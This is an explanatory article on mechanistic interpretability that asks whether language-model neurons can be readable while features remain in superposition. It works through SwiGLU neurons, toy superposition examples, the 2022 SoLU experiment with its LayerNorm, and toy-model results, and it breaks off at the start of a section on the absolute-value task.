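# Can a neural network have readable neurons and superposition at the same time?

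## Neurons, features and superposition: what the question asks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs from its inputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training process. No programmer chooses them, so nobody can look up what a given part of the network is for. A neuron, which outputs one number for each input, is the smallest part that might have a distinct role. If every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, researchers could describe the neurons one at a time and combine the descriptions into an account of the whole network.

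Reading individual neurons in language models looked hopeless for some years. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that the neurons of current language models are mostly readable, and others disputed this. A neuron can respond to one thing whenever it fires strongly and still carry traces of other things when it fires weakly, so a network could in principle have both readable neurons and superposition. Whether real networks do depends partly on experimental results and partly on how "readable" and "superposition" are defined.

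### Inside an MLP layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model uses the stream to predict the next token. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time and contain the neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has a stream of 4,096 numbers per token and 32 MLP layers of 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 neurons in all.

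Write x for the residual stream as it enters an MLP layer. A neuron of the plain kind computes

a = ReLU(r · x + b)

Here r is a list of weights as long as x. The dot product r · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x resembles the pattern in r. The constant b shifts the total up or down, and ReLU replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one alone. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, where w is a second list of weights, called its output vector. Training fixes r, b and w, and only a varies from input to input, so the neuron can only add larger or smaller multiples of w to the stream.

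Most recent language models use a different design, SwiGLU, in which two dot products determine the activation:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Engineers call the first factor the gate and the second the up-projection. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smoothed version of ReLU. It is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is very negative, and never below about −0.28. The neuron still adds a × w to the stream.

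The gate mostly determines whether the neuron fires, and the up-projection determines the sign. If g · x is 4, the gate factor is about 3.9, so the activation is about 11.8 when u · x is 3 and about −11.8 when u · x is −3. If g · x is −4, the gate factor is only about −0.07, and the same two values of u · x give activations of about −0.2 and 0.2.

A ReLU neuron outputs either zero or a positive value. A SwiGLU neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and unrelated inputs can produce the two signs. When the sign changes, what the neuron adds to the stream also flips, from w to −w. Researchers therefore count the two signs separately and call each one a pole. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. It adds the token "John" to the stream for prompts about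 the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its working contribution is −w, and anyone who examined only its positive activations would miss this function. The neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and scripture if judged by the texts that activate it, but it has a single function if judged by what it adds.

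### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". This definition is vague. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of much of the vocabulary used here, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively used one, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They acknowledged that this is slightly circular, but it does clarify what it means for features to share a neuron, since two features that share one in a small network would each have their own in a larger one.

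The usual model of how networks hold features is geometric. A layer with m neurons outputs m numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. Each feature has its own direction in that space, and the layer's output is the sum of the directions of the active features, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. This model is a hypothesis with known failures. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Any count of features in superposition is a count of directions, so its reliability depends on how well this geometric model describes features.

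Elhage and colleagues say that a space has a privileged basis when the architecture singles out particular axes. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate all its activations together, compensate in the weights of every layer that uses or adds to them, and get a model that behaves identically. The neurons of an MLP layer do form a privileged basis, because the ReLU or SiLU acts on each neuron separately, and rotating its inputs would change which values it suppresses. It makes little sense to ask whether an axis means anything unless the space has a privileged basis. Having one creates some incentive for features to align with neurons during training, but does not guarantee that they will.

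A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A layer in superposition represents more than m features, so some of their directions must overlap rather than be perpendicular. This overlap causes interference, the error that one feature introduces into the reading of another. The definition that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) adopt in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also requires that the features can be read back to some stated accuracy, since otherwise the layer has lost them.

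### Three features in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues work through an example small enough to check by hand, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had seen emerge in small trained networks. Take a plane and place three feature directions at 120 degrees to one another:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each feature direction has length 1, and any two have a dot product of −0.5. You read a feature back by taking the dot product of the layer's output with that feature's direction.

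Suppose only the first feature is active, with value 1. The output is d1, and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The first is correct, but the other two should be zero, so they are interference. Features in this example are never negative, so a ReLU after the readout can safely set negative readings to zero, leaving the correct values 1, 0 and 0. This works for any positive value t, because the readings are then t, −t/2 and −t/2.

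| Active features | Readings | After the ReLU | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

When two features are active, each reduces the other's reading by half. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the output is zero, the same as when none are active, so no method of reading the output can tell those two inputs apart.

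Superposition is therefore worth having only if the features rarely occur together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs that activate any feature activate two or more. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%. Researchers call features that are seldom active sparse.

The ReLU is just as necessary. Without it, the false readings of −0.5 appear whenever any feature is active, however rarely that happens. Shi and colleagues quantify this for an even smaller case, two features pointing in opposite directions along a single axis. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variation in both, while the best purely linear readout never recovers more than half.

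Three directions in a plane are also an unusually crowded case. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the least total overlap that a set of directions can have, and the 120-degree arrangement reaches that minimum. By the same formula, 2,000 features could fit into 1,000 dimensions with a typical overlap of about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for three features in a plane. With an overlap of 0.02, one active feature disturbs the reading of each of the others only slightly, though it may disturb a great many of them.

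### Polysemantic neurons and superposed features

Superposition concerns the directions of features, regardless of how the neuron axes are oriented, whereas polysemanticity concerns single neurons. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. People often use "polysemantic" and "in superposition" interchangeably because researchers proposed superposition largely to explain polysemantic neurons, but one can easily occur without the other.

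If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features at about 0.71 of full strength. The neurons would now be called polysemantic, but the two directions are still perpendicular, so each feature can be read exactly, without interference, and there is no superposition. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues review experiments on small networks with more than enough neurons for every feature, in which random starting weights still put several features on the same neuron and training left them there. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a layer has too few neurons for its features.

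A layer in superposition can still contain perfectly monosemantic neurons. For example, suppose a layer has three neurons whose activations can be positive or negative. One feature lies along the first neuron alone, and three more lie 120 degrees apart in the plane of the other two neurons. The layer is in superposition because it holds four features in three dimensions, yet the first neuron responds to a single feature at every level of activation. Elhage and colleagues report that both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can form in their trained toy models.

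Such a layer cannot be monosemantic throughout, however. Every feature has to move at least one neuron, so if there are more features than neurons, some neuron must respond to at least two of them. But one of those responses may be so faint that it is easy to overlook. Imagine a layer of 100 neurons, each of which outputs 1 when its own feature is present. Add one more feature, which raises every neuron by 0.1. The direction of the extra feature has length 1, because the squares of a hundred entries of 0.1 add up to 1, so the layer represents it as strongly as the others. It overlaps each of them by only 0.1. Someone who looked only at strong activations would find a single clear meaning for each of the 100 neurons and could miss the extra feature. A feature is hidden if the network uses it but no single neuron's description reveals it.

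### Three claims about readable neurons

A neuron is readable over a range of activation if a person or a model can briefly and correctly describe what it responds to in that range. A readable neuron need not be monosemantic, since a short description may cover two unrelated things it responds to. Because readability depends on the range, "the neurons are readable" can mean at least three claims of quite different strength.

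The most modest claim, which we can call the strong-activation claim, is that neurons are readable when strongly active. It holds in the imaginary layer of 100 neurons, even with the extra feature. Its importance depends on how much of a network's computation relies on strong activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their effect on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If that is right, the strong-activation claim covers much of neurons' effect on later layers, even though it doesn't cover most of their activations.

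The whole-range claim is that neurons are readable at every level of activation, including small ones. It fails in the 100-neuron layer, but so narrowly that a researcher might well not notice. If the extra feature is as common as the others and independent of them, a description of a neuron that omits the extra feature still accounts for about 99% of the variation in that neuron's activation, which is excellent by any ordinary standard.

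The completeness claim is that the descriptions of all the neurons together account for what the layer computes. This claim fails for the same layer. Each of the 100 descriptions is 99% right, but together they omit an entire feature, because the small part missing from each one belongs to that feature. Exact descriptions of every neuron would leave nothing out, but real descriptions are short and approximate, and errors too small to matter in one neuron can add up to a missing feature when many neurons share them. Even very good scores for individual neurons are therefore not evidence of completeness.

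### The main positions

In a 2022 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers described training language models with SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons readable. They came to suspect that the resulting neurons were readable when strongly active, but that superposition survived in their weak activations.

Anthropic (2023) held that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and looked for features with a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from the view that neurons are polysemantic, and adds that even with a perfect list of features, the features would interfere with one another in the narrow residual stream.

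Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that most neurons were readable all along. HeContends that the field drew the wrong lesson from famous counterexamples, such as an image-model neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, make the weaker claim that some neurons are truly polysemantic but most have one dominant role. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who are outside the company, support this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they find that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders.

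*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies that larger models need more neurons on each token, though a smaller share of their total, so any account built from neurons gets longer as models grow.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but none in the MLP neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream is more crowded than the neurons because all 459,000 neurons add their output vectors to a space with room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions.

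## The claim that both can hold: the SoLU experiment

The suggestion that a network can have readable neurons and superposition at the same time came out of an attempt to get rid of superposition. By 2022, researchers at Anthropic had worked out how some very small transformers without MLP layers operate, but they had made little progress with MLP neurons, especially those in the first MLP layer. In *Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues changed the network's architecture, rather than the method of interpreting it, in the hope that training would produce neurons that are easier to read.

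### Making neurons compete

The ordinary models in their comparison used an activation function called GeLU, another smoothed version of ReLU. It is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid is a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own input. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on the inputs to every neuron in the layer, and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

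SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the neurons' inputs, one number per neuron (in the earlier formulas, x was the residual stream), and the asterisk means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The softmax raises e to the power of each input and divides each result by the total. Every neuron gets a share between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1, so a larger share for one neuron leaves less for the others.

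Each neuron's share is proportional to the exponential of its input, so the largest inputs get almost all of the total. In a layer of four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the two large inputs get shares of 0.48 each and the two small ones get 0.02 each. Multiplying each input by its share gives activations of about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02). A single large input is barely reduced. With inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's share is 54.6/57.6, or about 0.95, and the activations are about (3.79, 0, 0, 0). With inputs (1, 1, 1, 1), each share is a quarter, so the activations are (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

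A feature with a neuron to itself therefore passes through SoLU nearly unchanged, while a feature spread thinly over many neurons comes out much weaker. Elhage and colleagues hoped this would make features more likely to get their own neurons during training.

In preliminary experiments, the neurons looked much more readable, but the models performed worse. A model with SoLU performed about as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. You would expect this if ordinary networks use superposition to hold extra features and SoLU was preventing them from doing so.

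Elhage and colleagues removed this loss in performance by inserting a LayerNorm between the SoLU and the neurons' output vectors. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a token's list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so the list always has the same overall magnitude. They added it because they thought the activations might be badly scaled, which might be making training harder.

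With the LayerNorm, SoLU models matched ordinary ones at every size from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. The difference in loss (average prediction error, measured in nats) was never larger than the effect of changing a model's size by 5%. It was usually about 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3. On seven sets of test questions, neither design was better overall, though SoLU models did better at arithmetic and ordinary ones at trivia. Training slowed by less than 1%.

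### How a weak pattern gets through

Elhage and colleagues later concluded that the LayerNorm had probably done more than fix the scale. It divides each list by that list's own standard deviation, so it enlarges the list again however much SoLU has shrunk it as a whole. The figures below show the consequences for four neurons, leaving out the LayerNorm's learned scales and the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

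| Pattern | Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input to one neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Weak pattern over all four | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Both together | (5, 1, −1, −1) | (4.89, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Weak pattern with a weaker single input | (2, 1, −1, −1) | (1.36, 0.25, −0.03, −0.03) | (1.70, −0.24, −0.73, −0.73) |

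SoLU cuts the spread pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) to less than half its size. The four activations then have a mean of 0.19, and each is 0.25 away from it. Subtracting 0.19 and dividing by 0.25 gives back (1, 1, −1, −1). This recovers the pattern's shape but not its strength, since (2, 2, −2, −2) would also become (1, 1, −1, −1). Some patterns don't come back at all. For example, subtracting the mean from (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) leaves only zeros.

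When the strong input and the spread pattern occur together, the result is almost the same as for the strong input alone. The second and third neurons differ by 2 when the spread pattern occurs alone, but by only 0.01 when the strong input accompanies it. SoLU causes most of this masking, since applying LayerNorm directly to (5, 1, −1, −1) would give (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82), a difference of 0.82. A smaller single input masks the pattern less, and an input of 1 instead of 4 leaves a difference of 0.49.

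Elhage and colleagues hypothesised from this behaviour that features fall into two tiers. Some features line up with single neurons and dominate the layer's output whenever they are strongly present. Others are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is present, because the LayerNorm scales them up only then.

Even four neurons can hold seven features this way. Four of the features have one neuron each, and the other three are spread across all four neurons in the patterns (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). After the LayerNorm, no two of the seven directions overlap by more than 0.58, so a later layer with a threshold of 0.8 could identify the active feature if only one was active. If a strong neuron-aligned feature and a spread one occurred together, the later layer would detect only the neuron-aligned one. The layer is in superposition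 because it holds seven features in four dimensions, yet each neuron's strongest activations all come from a single feature.

The three spread patterns are hidden features. The hidden feature in the earlier imaginary layer of 100 neurons was always faint in every neuron, but a spread pattern in a SoLU layer is faint before the LayerNorm and strong after it. Before the LayerNorm, the first neuron responds 8.6 times as strongly to its own feature as to the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). After it, the neuron responds only 1.7 times as strongly. Elhage and colleagues judged readability from the activations before the LayerNorm, but later layers receive the activations after it.

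The place of measurement matters for another reason. The softmax divides all the neurons' values for a token by the same total, and the LayerNorm cancels any such common factor, so

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))

Replacing SoLU with a simpler function, which multiplies each neuron's input by e to the power of that input independently of the other neurons, would not change the output of the LayerNorm that follows. A network with SoLU and one with this simpler function could behave identically but have different activations before the LayerNorm. Some of the tidiness of SoLU activations may therefore have no effect on what the network computes.

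### How many neurons people could read

To measure readability, three of the researchers judged neurons without knowing which model each came from. They had one to two minutes to judge each neuron from about 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which it fired strongly. Red shading showed how strongly it fired. The researchers marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

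The researchers judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). They also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660 neurons.

In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons passed. With 240 neurons of each kind, that gap is far too large to be chance. At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank. Neurons in the largest model seemed to them to represent more sophisticated concepts, which might take longer than two minutes to recognise, but they also thought something about training very deep models might weaken SoLU's effect.

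The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so the LayerNorm alone may have provided about half of the improvement, without any competition between neurons. But with 60 neurons per model, a gap of 12 or 13 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the LayerNorm could also have provided nearly all of the improvement or almost none.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) provides independent evidence that the position of a LayerNorm can affect neurons. It describes the OPT family of models, in which the 350-million-parameter version applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP block, while the other versions apply it before. The 350-million-parameter version has no dead neurons (neurons that never fire), and its neurons do not respond to a small set of phrases as those in the other versions do. The model was not built as a controlled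 comparison, but these differences are a reason to take the LayerNorm-only result seriously.

All three judges passed about 60% of SoLU neurons, but they disagreed about ordinary neurons, of which one judge passed about 20% and the other two about 40%. When they discussed it afterwards, they found that the stricter judge had been less willing to overlook small activations. Elhage and colleagues note that the benefit of SoLU may be larger by a stricter standard. The same results also allow a less encouraging interpretation, because SoLU shrinks small activations before anyone sees them. A judge who penalises visible small activations will therefore find less to penalise in a SoLU neuron, even if the features behind those activations are still there.

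Elhage and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in the test. The judges saw few passages in which a pattern was present but the neuron did not fire, so a neuron that fired on only some references to music could pass as a music neuron. The judges could also miss a correct explanation because they had only two minutes. Both kinds of error presumably affected ordinary and SoLU neurons alike, so they cast more doubt on the percentages than on the difference between them.

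The interpretations of some neurons rested on better evidence than a quick look at examples. In a one-layer model, only the prediction comes after the MLP layer, so a neuron's output weights show which tokens it makes more likely. One SoLU neuron fired on base64, a way of encoding data as a string of mixed-case letters and digits. Its output weights made random-looking mixed-case fragments more likely and common English words less likely. A wrong guess based on examples would be unlikely to match the output weights so well.

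In larger SoLU models, Elhage and colleagues found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and a neuron that fired on numbers only when they were counts of people. The early layers, which they had been unable to interpret before, contained many neurons that joined tokens back into words, such as "Trend" and "ing" into "Trending". Late layers contained neurons that did the reverse. These findings support the strong-activation claim for many neurons, but they do not show what the same neurons do when they fire weakly.

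### The neuron for "left" and "right"

To look at weak activations, Elhage and colleagues collected examples from the whole range of a neuron's activation, before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed readable, they found many more examples that did not fit the neuron's apparent meaning after the LayerNorm than before it, especially among weak activations.

One of the researchers made a rough count for a single neuron, which responded to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, and they were concentrated at low activations. He knew which examples were which and what he hoped to find, so the count could be biased, but Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact.

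The two-tier hypothesis predicts this pattern. On a token where no neuron-aligned feature is present, the LayerNorm would enlarge the features spread across many neurons, and the "left" and "right" neuron would activate for reasons unrelated to either word.

But the LayerNorm also enlarges meaningless activity. Suppose a token contains nothing of interest to a layer and the inputs are just noise, (0.1, −0.1, 0.05, −0.05). After SoLU and LayerNorm they become about (1.31, −1.22, 0.58, −0.68), as large as any real feature. The count therefore shows that later layers receive unrelated activity from the readable neuron, but not that this activity represents features or that the network would do worse without it. The whole-range claim fails for this neuron after the LayerNorm either way, but superposition requires features, so the count is not enough to establish it.

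### What the researchers concluded

Elhage and colleagues drew two conclusions. The first was that interpretability and superposition could coexist, because SoLU would push some features onto single neurons even if the LayerNorm let others through in weak activations. The arithmetic above shows that this is possible, and the "left" and "right" neuron is some evidence that it happened.

The second was that superposition is a real cause of polysemantic neurons in language models. Performance fell when SoLU discouraged superposition and recovered when the LayerNorm permitted it again. They called this "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for preferring superposition to other explanations. Later that year, their colleagues published experiments with toy models of superposition that addressed the question more directly.

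"Softmax Linear Units" describes SoLU as a net improvement because it let the researchers understand many features that they could not find before. But the paper also calls SoLU a "double-edged sword", because features outside the readable neurons were probably essential to the model's performance and might be harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at SoLU activations could also wrongly think they understood everything. The paper accepts the strong-activation claim for about 60% of neurons and rejects the completeness claim.

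After publication, they added a note that weakened the case further. They had hoped that a neuron that was monosemantic when strongly active would tend to be monosemantic in general. More experiments made them doubt this, at least once researchers start trying to make strong activations monosemantic. A neuron's top examples are therefore probably a poor guide for anyone designing an architecture to have monosemantic neurons.

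This criticism applies especially to SoLU, because SoLU was designed to clean up strong activations and the judges looked only at strong activations. It applies less to ordinary networks, which nobody has trained with that aim, so their clean strong activations might still be a reasonable sign of clean neurons.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Oikarinen and Weng, separately supports the general worry. They found that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs that cause lower activations are often quite different from the top ones and hard to predict from them. Tigges and colleagues' finding that most of a neuron's effect comes from its extreme activations does not necessarily contradict this, because they count everything above the 97th percentile. In a sample of a million tokens, that is 30,000 tokens,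 whereas the SoLU judges saw about 20 passages.

Later researchers have not always kept these qualifications. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) introduces a method for describing neurons automatically and tests it on a public six-layer SoLU model, on the grounds that SoLU models have more neurons that represent a single feature. The 2022 study showed only that SoLU models have more neurons whose strongest firings share a single theme.

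Later writing has also treated the idea that the LayerNorm lets features through as more settled than it is. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the whole field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give it as the main limitation of SoLU. They suggest that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition, and that constraining the whole network may work better. This is plausible, but the evidence they cite is the 2022 paper, which offered the idea only as a hypothesis.

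### Could the LayerNorm have helped for other reasons?

Elhage and colleagues originally added the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. If it did only that, the recovery in performance would not be evidence for or against superposition.

SoLU has a serious problem with scale. With four neurons, an input of 4 to one neuron and 0 to the others gives an activation of 3.79. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the same input would give an activation of about 0.05, because the softmax divides by a sum over all 4,096. In that layer, a neuron's input has to exceed the rest by about 8.3 for the neuron to get half of the softmax total. Early in training, before any neuron's input is much larger than the rest, the layer would add almost nothing to the residual stream. This might also explain why SoLU alone hurt larger models more, which Elhage and colleagues took as a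 sign of superposition. However, they split the softmax into blocks of neurons in their larger models, which would have limited the effect.

In *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured a similar problem in a network that translates German into English. They replaced the ReLU in its MLP layers with a plain softmax, which, unlike SoLU, does not multiply the shares by the inputs. The score for translation quality (BLEU, where higher is better) fell from 34.22 to 33.08. The ratio of the MLP output's variance to the residual stream's variance fell from 0.27 to 0.01, so what the neurons added was very small compared with what was already in the stream. Adding a LayerNorm to the MLP output raised the ratio to 0.34 and brought the score back to 34.21.

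Shen and colleagues' result closely resembles the SoLU result, including the almost complete recovery, but they explain it without mentioning superposition. They attribute the damage to outputs that are too small and to a softmax so concentrated that most neurons receive too little training signal to learn anything useful. The two experiments are not quite the same, however, because their LayerNorm acts on the layer's combined output rather than on individual activations, as in the SoLU models.

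A LayerNorm after the activation function can help even when there is no softmax to correct for. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021), in *NormFormer*, added one there in ordinary GeLU models, along with several other changes. In a model of 125 million parameters, removing only that LayerNorm raised perplexity from 15.88 to 16.14. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) They attribute the benefit to the sizes of the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust weights. In a standard transformer the early layers get much larger gradients than the late ones, and the extra LayerNorms even them out.

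That benefit seems too small to account for the whole recovery of the SoLU models. The change in perplexity is about 0.016 nats. Elhage and colleagues equate a 5% change in model size with about 0.01 nats, so performing like a model 30 to 50% smaller would raise the loss by roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats. The LayerNorm in their models therefore recovered about four to nine times as much as the one in Shleifer and colleagues' model. The comparison is rough, since the models and data differ, but it suggests that the LayerNorm repaired some damage specific to SoLU. We can't tell from it whether the damage was to the scale or to superposition.

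It also raises a doubt about whether SoLU really leaves performance unharmed. Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models that had the extra LayerNorm with ordinary models that did not. If the extra LayerNorm would also have improved an ordinary model by 0.016 nats, then SoLU still hurts performance, by the equivalent of perhaps 8% of model size. On the other hand, they used training settings developed for ordinary models and never tuned them for SoLU. Better settings might have improved the SoLU models and also reduced the original penalty of 30 to 50%.

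In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found another sign that SoLU still has a drawback. They took SoLU and GeLU models with three or four layers, joined the early layers of one to the late layers of another, and trained only a linear connection between them. At every layer they tried, the loss rose more when a SoLU model's early layers fed into a GeLU model's late layers than the other way round. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so that GeLU models hold information that SoLU models lack.

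That would fit a network that had lost some of its superposed features. But in Brown and colleagues' control experiments, joining two identical SoLU models worked better than joining two identical GeLU models, so SoLU models may be easier to join to anything. If this is because their late layers tolerate imperfect input better, part of the asymmetry does not come from how much information the early layers hold.

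The scale and superposition explanations are hard to separate even in principle. SoLU shrinks a token's activations slightly when one neuron dominates and severely when none does. Training could offset a uniform shrinkage by enlarging the output weights, but no fixed set of weights can correct shrinkage that varies from token to token. The LayerNorm can, because it rescales each token's activations separately. This restores a normal scale to the tokens on which no neuron dominates, which are also the tokens on which features spread across several neurons would get through.

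The recovery in performance is weak evidence that language models rely on superposition, and weaker than Elhage and colleagues suggest by calling it "circumstantial", since a problem of scale would have produced the same sequence of results. The case for coexistence rests instead on the arithmetic, which shows that SoLU with LayerNorm allows both readable neurons and superposition, and on the weak, unrelated activity that readable neurons show after the LayerNorm.

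A more direct experiment would be to train SoLU models with the LayerNorm but set every activation below some threshold to zero before the LayerNorm enlarges it. If performance held up, the LayerNorm must have helped mainly by correcting the scale of strong activations. If performance dropped towards the level of SoLU alone, the network must depend on something in the weak activations, though one would still have to check that the threshold itself had not made training harder. Elhage and colleagues did not try this. Tigges and colleagues zeroed weak activations in 2026, but in a SwiGLU model that had already finished training.

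## What toy models predict about mixed populations of neurons

The SoLU results were hard to interpret because nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so nobody could check whether the weak activations contained any. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published three months later, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks small enough that they could choose the features. The trained weights then showed which features had their own neuron, which shared neurons, and which the network did not represent.

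### The set-up

Each input is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. It is easier to follow the results in terms of density, 1 − S, which is the fraction of inputs on which a feature is active. The network squeezes the n features into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

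h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every feature's direction, as in the earlier example of three features in a plane. A negative bias b removes small amounts of interference, at the cost of shrinking the true values. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance I:

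L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

When features are dense, a network with m dimensions keeps the m most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest, as a purely linear network would at any density. When features are sparser, it keeps more of them. With five features and two dimensions, it keeps two features at full density, four at 20% density, in two pairs of opposite directions, and all five at 10%, arranged as a pentagon.

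These changes are abrupt because the better arrangement switches at a particular density. The smallest case has two equally important features, each with density p, and a single hidden dimension. The network can store the first feature and always guess the average value of the second, which gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store both as an opposed pair, with directions 1 and −1, which causes errors only when both are active and gives an expected error of p²/3. The opposed pair has the lower error only when p is below 4/7. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, storing both is better only below a density of 0.16. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of switch a phase change, and they found similarly sharp boundaries in trained networks.

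### From monosemantic to polysemantic neurons

The hidden layer of this network has no privileged basis, so Elhage and colleagues created neurons by adding a ReLU to it:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The researchers used ten features and five neurons, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before. At each density, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

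| Density | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 or more | 5 | None | 5 |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2, sharing three features | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3, sharing five features | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4, sharing six features | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | None | 5, sharing eight features | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | None | 5, sharing ten features | 10 |

In the middle of this range, at densities of 0.2 to 0.5, one layer contains both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The three most important features each have their own neuron, and the next three share the other two neurons in a kind of binary code. These three features have the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Since the ReLU sets negative values to zero, they produce the activations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pair of activations identifies the feature, but either neuron alone is ambiguous,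 even at its maximum activation.

In the toy network, some neurons are clean and others are mixed, however active they are. This differs from the two tiers proposed for SoLU, in which the same neuron is clean when strongly active and mixed when weakly active.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the hidden ReLU doesn't help this network copy numbers, which is a serious weakness. If the hidden neurons have their own biases, training makes those biases positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where the ReLU leaves its input unchanged. The researchers therefore turned to a task that requires the ReLU.

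### Strong and weak activations in the absolute-value task

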